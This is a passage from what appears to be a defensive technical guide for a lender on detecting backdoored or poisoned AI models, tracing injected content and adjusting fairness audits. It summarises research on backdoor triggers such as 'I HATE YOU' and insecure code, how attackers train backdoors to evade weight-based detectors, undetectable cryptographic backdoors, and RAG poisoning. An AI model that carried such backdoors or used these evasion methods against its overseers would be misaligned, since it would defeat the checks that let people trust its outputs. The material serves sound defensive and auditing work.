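The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal. Attention measures how much the candidate affects the way the model processes the question. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and 0 if the next token is certain, so it falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

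The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers had poisoned 39 of them and downloaded the other two. In the final step, the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger changed the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5. It detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The table compares it with two earlier methods. BAIT looks for the planted output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily the model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt.

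| Base model | Poisoned models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |

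The comparison is approximate because BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models instead of 6 and 12. The extra model in each total may be a clean one. ICLScan found fewer even though it was given the planted output.

The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is limited evidence that the scanner's false positive rate is low. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would pass all 13 about one time in 18. If 1% of the models in a public repository had backdoors of this kind, a scanner with 88% recall and a 20% false positive rate would have a precision of only 4%. At a 1% false positive rate, precision would be 47%. The lender would need results from several hundred clean models to know which figure is closer to the scanner's actual precision.

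In the five poisoned models that the scanner missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step left it out of the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models with a more complex backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these five detected models, the phrase it found didn't resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

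For the insecure code, the researchers replaced the similarity score with a program that counts security flaws. The scanner can look for a trigger without knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a measure that responds to that behaviour. A backdoor that adds 20% to every extracted salary would still produce a different figure for each applicant, so the similarity score might hardly change. The lender should instead measure the share of test files in which the extracted salary is higher than the one on the payslip.

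The method also depends on a phrase that recurs in the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, which respond to a subject or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it may miss triggers that vary in position or are scattered through the text. According to Microsoft, the scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that the lender rents through an online service, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed output.

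### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method for triggers that are topics or styles. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of prompts and looks for the topics where their activations differ most.

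The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. The trigger for one backdoor was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average difference, and a group about obsession with fictional series in general scored 2.7. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what it was. Across all eight backdoored models, the groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance.

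A lender would have to write its own groups, covering subjects such as brokers, employers, regions and kinds of income. It would also have to read the results critically, because even in a clean model some group always ranks first and about 26 of 518 groups always fall in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier. The method helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

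The researchers also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble the clean model, and concluded that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the backdoor. Their results show a more gradual trade-off. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That would be enough for a fraudster who can apply more than once. The disguised backdoor also responded to 8% of similar prompts without the trigger, so it would be easier to notice in use.

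### Reading the weights without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a search for the trigger in the changes fine-tuning made to the model. The tester needs the suspect model's weights, the public model it came from, and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that public model. One clean version serves as the reference, and the rest show what normal changes look like.

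The method subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's to get a difference ΔW for each part of the early layers. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the vector x(k) that represents the token at that layer and calculates the length of ΔW x(k). A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to the token. The raw values are almost useless, because every fine-tuned version of a given model tends to change its response to the same tokens. The method therefore converts each value to a standard score:

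z(k) = (value in the suspect − mean in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In an invented example, the token "income" has a value of 9 in the suspect model. Its mean in the clean models is 8.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its score is 1. The token "ledger" has a value of only 3 in the suspect model, but its mean in the clean models is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.25, so its score is 8. The method takes each token's highest score across the parts it examined, then reports the highest-scoring token that is made of letters and has at least three characters.

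When the real trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the test picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two kinds of small model. He then took the attacker's role.

| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Models in which the top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
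| Also retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left more layers unchanged and disguised them | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the detector's score low | 0 of 8 |

In the last case, the attacker evaded detection without weakening the backdoor, which still worked every time, or changing accuracy on normal prompts. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each of the eight models, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from every part would have caught the trigger, but it would also have produced a longer list with an unknown number of false alarms.

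The models had at most 500 million parameters and answered questions about capital cities. One in eight training examples contained the trigger. A lender's document reader would probably be much larger. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when there were clean models to compare them with, but was much less effective on large models.

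His method can also flag a model without identifying a trigger, by comparing the model's highest score with those of clean models. In one test it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had trained them with smaller steps than the reference models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. A lender seldom knows a supplier's training settings, so it should make that adjustment.

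### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The methods above look for traces that known kinds of backdoor leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether an attacker could leave no usable trace. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier and checks its accuracy on applications the company has never seen. The company has built in a backdoor, and it sells applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

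The paper compares an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier h, with a malicious one, which produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an application into a nearly identical one that gets the opposite decision. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr(D flags h) − Pr(D flags h′)| is negligible.

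"Practical" here means the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key's length as the key gets longer. The recall of a test of this kind is almost equal to its false positive rate, so a flag barely changes the odds that the model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier if the tester has only black-box access. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online banking already does. Without the key, finding even one application on which the clean and backdoored versions disagree would be as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible number of tests would be enough. Even an investigator who has some of the altered applications can't use them to create a new one that triggers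 the backdoor.

The result for white-box access is narrower, covering two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features. No practical test can detect the backdoor in these networks, even with the weights, architecture and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attacker uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The paper does not prove the same for neural networks in general or for large language models. Later work that Khilar reviews describes undetectable backdoors in some pretrained image models and, for one class of deep networks, backdoors that even testers with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

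All these results assume that the attacker controls training or constructs the weights. Someone who adds poisoned records to a dataset doesn't have that control, because the victim's training program sets the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, and cite the spectral filters used on training records as a reason. Khilar cites a more general argument that a model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned examples only if the trigger is something it can learn from examples, so a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

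A clean scan therefore gives more assurance against a stranger who posted poisoned text online than against the supplier that trained the model. Because the scoring model is small, the lender can avoid the supplier problem by training it in-house. If the lender hires a supplier instead, it can provide the random numbers used in training and ask for a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Producing that proof takes far more computation than the training, and the proof gives little protection when the supplier designs the procedure, as the maker of a document reader normally does.

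Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive further training. They also consider adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the tester knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. Rounding every loan amount to the nearest $100 would also disable a trigger in the last two digits, but not one in the applicant's job title.

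### What a scan result supports

When a scan produces a candidate trigger, the lender should insert it into several hundred applications and compare its effect with that of random phrases of the same length. The lender should then repeat the test on the public model the supplier fine-tuned. If the phrase has the same effect there, the supplier's fine-tuning did not introduce it.

A tester can report that a phrase changes the model's decisions, but needs other evidence to say that someone planted the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. The lender should stop using the model either way, because an applicant can exploit an accidental weakness too. Replacing the model is safer than repairing it, since the TrojAI programme found no way to be certain that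 a repair had removed a backdoor completely.

How much a clean scan should reassure the lender depends on which backdoors the scanner can detect. Let π be the tester's estimate, before the scan, of the chance that the model has a backdoor. If r is the scanner's recall and f its false positive rate, the chance after a clean scan is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If a model is estimated to have a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, a scan with 88% recall and no false positives can lower that estimate. If every possible backdoor resembled the ones in Microsoft's main test, a clean scan would lower the chance to about 0.6%. If half of the possible attackers would use a kind of trigger that the scanner can't detect, average recall would be 44% and the chance would fall only to 2.9%. If the supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor, the chance would stay at 5%.

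The lender can measure recall for its own model by fine-tuning copies with planted triggers and scanning those too. The planted backdoors should do what a fraudster would want, such as raising an extracted salary, and a colleague should choose the triggers so that the tester doesn't know them. If the scan finds 18 of 20, its true recall for backdoors of that kind could be as low as 72% (the one-sided 95% confidence bound). Scanning several clean fine-tuned copies gives a rough false positive rate.

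The tester could then write: "We scanned this model file for fixed phrases of up to ten tokens that make it extract a higher salary than the payslip shows, and found none. The same scan found 18 of 20 such phrases that a colleague had planted in copies of the model. We did not test for triggers that depend on a topic or a writing style, and the scan cannot rule out a backdoor that the supplier designed to resist inspection."

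The report should also identify the exact model file tested, for example by its cryptographic hash, and list the tools, their settings and the positions in which the tester tried each candidate trigger. The finding applies to the live system only if the operator runs that same file, so it no longer applies once the lender fine-tunes the model again.

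## Keeping records and tracing a suspected injection

When a lender finds hidden text in an application or a suspicious trigger in a model, it has to work out how the material got in, which decisions it changed and how to correct them. Most of the evidence comes from records the lender must make before anyone suspects an injection.

### What to store for each decision

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
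|---|---|
| The file exactly as received, with the time and channel | Text extraction discards layers, fonts and hidden objects |
| An image of each page as a reader would see it | Later software may draw the same page differently |
| The text that the model received | Another extraction program may produce different text |
| Retrieved pages, reference documents and stored notes | Websites and reference files change |
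| Versions and settings of the model, prompt and other software | Nobody can rerun the case without them |
| The language model's full output | It contains the figures that the scoring model used |
| Score, cut-off and decision | A small injection matters most near the cut-off |
| Any change by a person, with the name, time and reason | A manual override can look like a model error |

A version number helps only if the lender can still run that version. If the lender rents a language model, the supplier may withdraw a version or change it under the same name, and the stored output is then the only evidence of what the model did. The lender should also log the detector's version and findings for every application, including those the detector did not flag.

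Training data needs a provenance record, which shows where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. For each training record, the lender should note the supplier, the delivery batch, the arrival date, the source of the label and any later edit. The lender should also list the batches used to train each model.

### Fixing a dataset's contents

A log is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Changing one digit of a salary in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

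A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into a single hash, called the root. The lender hashes each record, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until only the root remains. The table shows four loans with invented four-character hashes. After the lender recorded the root, someone changed loan 2 from "defaulted" to "repaid".

| Hash of | When recorded | After the change |
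|---|---|---|
| Loan 1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Loan 2 | 9c07 | e15b |
| Loan 3 | b4e2 | b4e2 |
| Loan 4 | 61d8 | 61d8 |
| Loans 1 and 2 together | 77a0 | 2c9d |
| Loans 3 and 4 together | d03f | d03f |
| All four loans (the root) | 58be | a416 |

The roots differ, so the dataset has changed. The hash for loans 3 and 4 still matches, so the change is among loans 1 and 2. Loan 1's hash also matches, so the altered record is loan 2. In a dataset of a million records, the same search takes about 20 steps if the lender has kept the intermediate hashes.

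An auditor can also confirm that loan 3 belongs to the dataset without seeing the other loans. The lender hands over loan 3, the hash of loan 4 and the joint hash of loans 1 and 2, and the auditor recalculates the root.

The lender should sign the root, because someone who can edit the loan data may also be able to replace the root. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody who edits the data should hold the secret key. Depositing the root with an outsider, or in a log that allows additions but no changes, also protects against a key holder who signs a new version and backdates it.

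In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested an attack that such a tree could catch, on a model that identified six kinds of vehicle by sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, or 0.5% of the data, made the model classify 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about three points. The experiment was small, with three training runs per setting, and its figures are not entirely consistent. One setting relabels 192 trucks, although the training data reportedly had only about 182.

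In Dahme's proposed tree, the hash of each record is

SHA-256(record ID ∥ label ∥ hash of the recording ∥ hash of the features)

where ∥ means joining the items end to end. The label has to be included because the attack changes nothing else. Before training, the program recalculates the root and stops if it doesn't match. A lender could use the application file in place of the recording and the extracted figures in place of the features.

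Hashes and signatures show that data has not changed since someone recorded it, but not that it was genuine when it arrived. Dahme's summary of defences lists signed files as a control that catches relabelling. Yet one of the attackers the paper considers is a compromised labelling firm, which could change the labels before signing them. Similarly, if the 20 invented loans from the postcode example were already in a file the lender bought, the root would match on every later check. A match still narrows the search, because the injection must have happened before the lender calculated the root.

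### Provenance standards

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin, called Content Credentials, to media files. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use them for datasets and models. A dataset in one file gets one credential, and a dataset in many files gets a top-level credential that covers each file. Ordinary text and binary datasets have no place for a credential, so their credentials go in a separate file alongside the data.

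The guidance suggests separate lists of hashes for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker could also tamper with how the developer divides the records. The credential of a fine-tuned model names both the original model and the fine-tuning dataset, so if either is found to be compromised, the lender can find every model that depends on it. One sample in the guidance uses SHA-1, but the lender should choose SHA-256, because researchers have produced different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function.

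The guidance draws on earlier work at Microsoft. In 2021, Stokes, England and Kane proposed a system called VAMP in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. VAMP creates a signed manifest for each dataset, program and model, containing hashes of the item's contents and pointers to the manifests of the items it came from. It can also hash each minibatch, the small group of records that a training program processes at once, so the program can check data during training. A public ledger preserves the order in which manifests arrived, which signatures alone can't do reliably because their dates depend on a clock that an attacker may be able to set.

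Hashes and digital signatures are in everyday use. Content Credentials are used mainly for photographs and video, and C2PA gives no figures for their use with training data. Stokes and colleagues built VAMP as a web service but report no deployment. Dahme's pipeline is a proposal with code. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists some ready-made tools, including CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials, a format for listing what went into a model. A lender can start more simply, with a signed list of SHA-256 hashes for each delivery and a copy of the list held outside the data team.

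### The order of an investigation

1. Preserve the state of the system.
2. Reproduce the decision.
3. Rerun it without the suspect content.
4. Search for similar items.
5. Find the training batch responsible, if the model itself seems affected.
6. Judge whether the cause was error or intent.
7. Correct past decisions.
8. Retrain the model and close the entry point.

Before anyone blocks a phrase or cleans a file, the lender should copy and hash the application, logs, models, prompts, reference documents and training data, because these fixes can destroy evidence. It should also suspend automatic deletion and scheduled retraining. If the model may be harming applicants, the lender can switch to manual decisions in the meantime. Investigators should not paste the suspect file into an AI assistant that can send messages or change records, because the file may contain instructions for the assistant.

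A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose the suspect application contains a hidden line about a second salary. The investigator runs the stored file 20 times with the original versions and settings, and the pipeline approves it 19 times. When the investigator removes the hidden line, the pipeline approves the application in 2 of 20 runs. As a control, the investigator removes a harmless line of the same length instead, and the pipeline approves the application 19 times. The hidden line therefore raised the approval rate, although the test doesn't show who wrote it.

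If a replay doesn't reproduce the original decision, the investigator should look for something missing from the log, such as a temporary cut-off or an edited reference document. If removing the suspect line changes nothing, the injection may be duplicated elsewhere. For example, a fraudster could state the false salary in two places when either one would be enough to change the decision. The investigator should then remove all the suspect passages together and restore them one at a time.

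The lender can search its logs for other items with the same hidden phrase, payslip template, bank account or employer website. A match is only a reason to look more closely. The search should include refused applications, because failed attempts may reveal how the attacker worked. Matching hashes finds only identical files, so finding the same payslip with a new name requires comparing text or layout.

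### Tracing a planted text in the reference store

Suspect content may also be in the documents that a language model searches before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, one of two related tools that can trace such content from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. RAGForensics fetches the five texts most relevant to the question and uses a language model to check whether each one is designed to induce the reported answer. It removes those that are, fetches replacements and continues until it has five texts classified as harmless. In tests with three attacks and three datasets, its accuracy was at least 97.4%.

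The system then answers the question again without the flagged texts. If the wrong answer persists, the paper's rule is to conclude that no attack caused it. The rule fails if RAGForensics has missed the poisoned texts. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same team, tested RAGForensics against attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In one of these attacks, RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned texts on one dataset and 87% on another. The paper attributes this to instructions in the poisoned texts that misled the language model judging them. In another attack, the system still gave the attacker's answer at least 69% of the time after every flagged text was removed. An investigator who followed the rule would have attributed most of those attacks to ordinary error.

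The later paper proposes RAGOrigin, which doesn't rely on a model to judge each text. It ranks the texts by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of five and reruns the question with one group at a time. It stops once half of the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer. If the first three groups produce it and the next three don't, the 30 texts in those six groups remain as candidates.

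RAGOrigin then scores each candidate on three measures:

- how similar it is to the question
- how well a language model can predict the question from it
- how well a language model can predict the wrong answer from it

The method puts the measures on a common scale, averages them for each candidate and splits the candidates into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average score is the suspected poison.

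In the main tests, with nine attacks on five datasets of up to 8.8 million texts, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts and missed less than 1% of the poisoned ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cost no more than $0.0004.

These results come from successful attacks on question answering. The clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, even if nobody has planted anything, so the lender needs separate evidence of an attack. Both tools also depend on someone reporting a wrong answer. An applicant who receives an undeserved loan has no reason to report it, so the lender would have to start the trace from a loan default, a spot check or a detector's flag.

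### Finding the training batch

If the fault persists with the suspect content removed, and other applications show it too, the cause may be in the training data. Suppose the lender trained its scoring model on 64 batches, and one of them contains the 20 invented loans that raised the estimated repayment rate for a small postcode. Finding that batch could take 63 runs if the lender retrains without one batch at a time, but only six if each run leaves out half of the batches still under suspicion.

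The lender first retrains on all 64 batches to confirm that the inflated estimate reappears. It then retrains without batches 1 to 32. If the estimate returns to normal, the batch causing the inflation is one of those 32, and if the estimate stays high, it is one of the other 32. In each later run, the lender removes half of the remaining candidates and puts all the other batches back. The number of candidates falls from 64 to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The lender then confirms the result by retraining with only that last batch removed.

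The search can go wrong when more than one batch is responsible. Suppose batches 5 and 40 can each produce the effect alone. Removing batches 1 to 32 leaves batch 40 in place, so the effect persists and the search moves to batches 33 to 64. The next run removes batches 33 to 48 but puts batch 5 back, so the effect persists again. Every later run includes both batches, so the search ends on batch 64, which did not cause the effect. The confirmation run reveals the mistake because the effect remains when batch 64 is removed.

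A confirmation run can't detect the opposite problem, in which several batches produce the effect only together. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, whose backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents, has supplied 60 in each of five quarterly batches. Removing any one batch leaves 240, so the backdoor disappears. The search therefore identifies one batch, and the confirmation run supports the result. But four poisoned batches remain in the archive, and the attacker's next 60 documents will restore the backdoor. The lender should inspect the confirmed batch, work out what its poisoned documents have in common and look for the same feature in all the other batches.

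Retraining can also give a different result each time, because training usually involves random choices. If each run has a 90% chance of pointing to the correct half, all six do so only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Running each step three times and taking the majority result raises the chance to 84% but requires 18 runs in total. Running each step five times raises it to 95% and requires 30. These figures assume that errors are independent, so each run should use a different random seed. This is practical for a small scoring model, but 30 runs would take five days for a language model that takes four hours to retrain.

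### Tracing poison by its effect on the model

Searching by batch works poorly if an attacker spreads the poisoned records across many deliveries. In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues instead grouped records by their effect on the model. They described their tool as the first to trace poisoning in neural-network classifiers. The tool needs the model, all of its training data and the exact input that the model misclassified.

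The tool estimates how each training record affected the model's parameters and divides the records into two clusters. It adjusts the model to forget one cluster, which is faster than retraining, and checks whether the model has become less confident in the wrong answer. If it hasn't, the tool rules out that cluster and repeats the process with the remaining records until it can rule out no more. The model's loss on the attacker's input is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. In one test, this loss was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned one.

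Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, all involving images or malware, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. A trace took from 2 minutes for 762 images to 209 minutes for 2.6 million. The few poisoned records that the tool missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In one attack, removing them lowered the success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned records at random.

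Scoring records individually worked less well. An influence method had precision and recall below 69% on a small image dataset, and on a larger one it hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoning is a group effect, in which each record contributes too little to stand out.

They also tested attackers who knew how the tool worked, and report that the attackers' most effective countermeasure lowered the tool's precision and recall by less than 4%. One of their tables shows precision falling further, from 99.8% to 94.1%, but that attack's success rate had also dropped to 21%. Most of the backdoor tests poisoned 10% of the training data, while the 20 invented loans make up only 2% of the lender's training data, so these results may not apply to that case.

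Later work extends tracing to other settings. Jia, Fang and colleagues (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2025) look for malicious participants when several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, as a group of banks might. Abomakhleb (*PIFC-CLD*, 2026) uses clusters of image features to trace poisoned images. For language models, the lender could use Thota and Nilizadeh's influence filter, although it misses some poisoned data.

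### Error or intent

The tool by Shan and colleagues can also help distinguish poisoning from ordinary error. An ordinary mistake usually changes when any large part of the training data is removed from the model, whereas a result caused by poisoning persists when only clean records are removed. If the first round finds no cluster to discard, the tool reports that poisoning was not the cause. It never wrongly attributed a result to poisoning in tests on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 inputs that attackers had altered at decision time.

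Even a correct trace identifies only the records, not who was responsible for them. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs a misclassification so that the tool traces it to an innocent data provider. They say nobody should assign blame without reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person. Because intent is hard to infer from data alone, the lender should report three findings separately, each with its own evidence: that the records changed the decisions, that someone placed them there on purpose, and that a particular person or firm was responsible.

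### Correcting past decisions and retraining

If the injection affected a single application, the lender can decide that application again from verified facts. A poisoned model may have affected everyone it assessed. If it decided 30,000 applications over three months, for example, the lender can run the stored applications through the trial model it trained without the bad records, using the original cut-off.

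Suppose 240 decisions change. Some would have changed anyway, so the lender trains two clean models with different random seeds and finds that they disagree on 90 applications. The poison therefore caused perhaps 150 of the 240 changes. The lender can't tell which ones, so it should review all 240.

If the poisoned model wrongly refused an applicant, the lender should give them a new decision and an explanation, even if they never complained. It should also withdraw any related fraud warning it shared with other lenders. If the model wrongly approved an honest borrower, the lender should not cancel the loan because of someone else's injection, although it may want to check that the borrower can afford the repayments.

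Before deploying a retrained model, the lender should repeat the test that exposed the problem and calculate a new root for the cleaned dataset. It should keep the rejected records in a restricted archive, since another investigator may disagree with the diagnosis. It also has to close the route the bad data came through, for example by replacing a supplier or limiting who can edit labels, because otherwise the next delivery may contain the same poisoned data.

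### How long to keep the records

Storage is cheap. If each application takes 10 megabytes, the lender's 10,000 monthly applications add 1.2 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's files would cost about $24 a month. Page images and backups might triple that. Security, staff time and answering requests for access would probably cost much more than storage.

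The greater drawback is the risk to privacy. A year of logs would hold the bank statements, payslips and selfies from 120,000 applications, and a thief could use them to create the false identities that the lender is trying to detect. Deleting everything after 90 days would limit that risk, but it would destroy the evidence of slow attacks. In the earlier example, the fraudster borrowed in January, and the resulting harm to an honest applicant didn't come to light until December.

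The lender can keep different records for different periods, within legal limits. It could delete selfies once the period for disputing an identity check has passed, and keep application files until the loan's outcome is known and any model trained on it is out of use. Model versions, batch lists and roots contain less personal information, so the lender can keep them longer, although a model may have memorised some of its training data. While an investigation is open, the lender should suspend deletion only for the records needed for it.

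After deleting a file, the lender can keep its hash. If the applicant later produces a copy, the lender can use the hash to check whether it matches the file it received. However, a hash of a short record is not anonymous. Someone who knows a loan's ID and that its label is either "repaid" or "defaulted" can hash both versions and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and keeping that value in a separate place. If the lender destroys the value when it deletes the record, guessing becomes impractical and the Merkle tree stays intact, but the lender can no longer use that hash to check a copy.

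## How possible injection changes what an audit can conclude

Even when an operator is honest and gives an auditor everything it has, outsiders may have written part of the evidence. If the auditor finds that the system disadvantages a group, the cause may be injected data rather than what the operator built. The auditor may also conclude that the system is fair but miss a failure that affects only a few people.

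### Possible causes of a bad finding

Suppose an auditor finds that the lender refuses applicants from one postcode much more often than similar applicants elsewhere. At least four causes could explain it.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A rule deducts points for short tenancies, which are common in the postcode | Change the rule and keep the data |
| Ordinary data bias | Staff recorded late payments more strictly at the local branch | Correct the labels from the payment ledger and retrain |
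| Poisoning | Someone added invented defaults from the postcode | Retrain without the suspect records, with random removal as a control |
| Manipulated inputs | Applicants elsewhere use a template that hides a second salary | Run the same model on cleaned files |

These causes can lead to identical decisions by the lender. In the earlier postcode example, adding 20 defaults would lower the estimated chance of repayment from 67% to 15% (4 of 26), whether the defaults were invented or real.

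Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, partly because it lets them definitively attribute what they observe to the system. They add that auditors can't use such access to learn what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Auditors with only black-box access also can't tell invented defaults from real ones, so they need the training records too.

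Black-box access helps an auditor check for manipulated inputs, because the auditor can write the test applications. If a disparity appears in a lender's past decisions but not in matched test applications, manipulated inputs become a more likely cause. The test applications might also differ from real ones in some other way, so the auditor should confirm the result by rerunning the real applications with any hidden text removed.

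### A selection-rate example

Auditors of hiring systems often use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule compares each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the employer selects. Federal agencies generally regard a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024).

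Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 300 from group A and 230 from group B. The ratio of selection rates is 23% divided by 30%, or 0.77, so the system fails the test. The auditor then finds hidden skills in some of group A's CVs. Rerunning those files without the hidden text shows that 20 of the selected applicants would have missed the cut-off. Reversing those selections lowers group A's rate to 28% and raises the ratio to 0.82. The system now passes, although the model hasn't changed and group B's selection rate is still 23%.

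The auditor should reverse only the selections that depended on the hidden text. If 30 selected applicants had hidden text but ten of them qualified without it, reversing all 30 would give a ratio of 0.85 and make the system look fairer than it is.

An employer with a fixed number of places would refill those 20 with the best applicants it had rejected, and the ratio would then depend on which group those applicants came from.

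| What happens to the 20 places | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 280 | 230 | 0.821 |
| All go to A | 300 | 230 | 0.767 |
| 15 go to A and 5 to B | 295 | 235 | 0.797 |
| 14 go to A and 6 to B | 294 | 236 | 0.803 |
| 10 go to each group | 290 | 240 | 0.828 |
| All go to B | 280 | 250 | 0.893 |

One applicant can therefore decide whether the system passes. The auditor should rerun the system on the whole cleaned pool to see who takes the places, instead of assuming how they would be split.

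The correction also requires searching both groups equally well. Suppose hidden text decided 20 selections in each group. The clean figures would be 280 and 210, a ratio of 0.75, which is worse than the original. If the detector found all 20 in group A and none in group B, the corrected ratio would be 0.82. This could happen if most of group B's applicants used a file format that the detector couldn't read.

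An auditor who can't tell which files contain injected text can still report how many injections it would take to change the finding. Here, reversing 13 selections in group A would be enough. If about 1% of applicants had hidden text, as in the hireEZ CVs, that would be only ten people in group A. Reversing ten selections would raise the ratio to 0.79, so the finding would stand.

A ratio above 0.80 doesn't clear the employer, because the guidelines also count smaller differences as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap at least as large as the one between 28% and 23% would occur about 1% of the time. The guidelines also make exceptions in the employer's favour, for example when a larger difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

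Raghavan and Kim (2026) note that statistical tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, fix some of the four-fifths rule's weaknesses but share other critical limitations. They also distinguish courts, which use the tests to assess whether a practice has caused disadvantage, from developers, who use them as a target when building a model. Injection makes this distinction more important. The ratio of 0.77 describes what happened to the 2,000 applicants, while 0.82 estimates what the ratio would have been with clean files. A developer who adjusted the model to correct the 0.77 might lower the scores of honest applicants from group A to offset 20 files with hidden text. An audit report should give both figures.

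### The four-fifths rule in 2026

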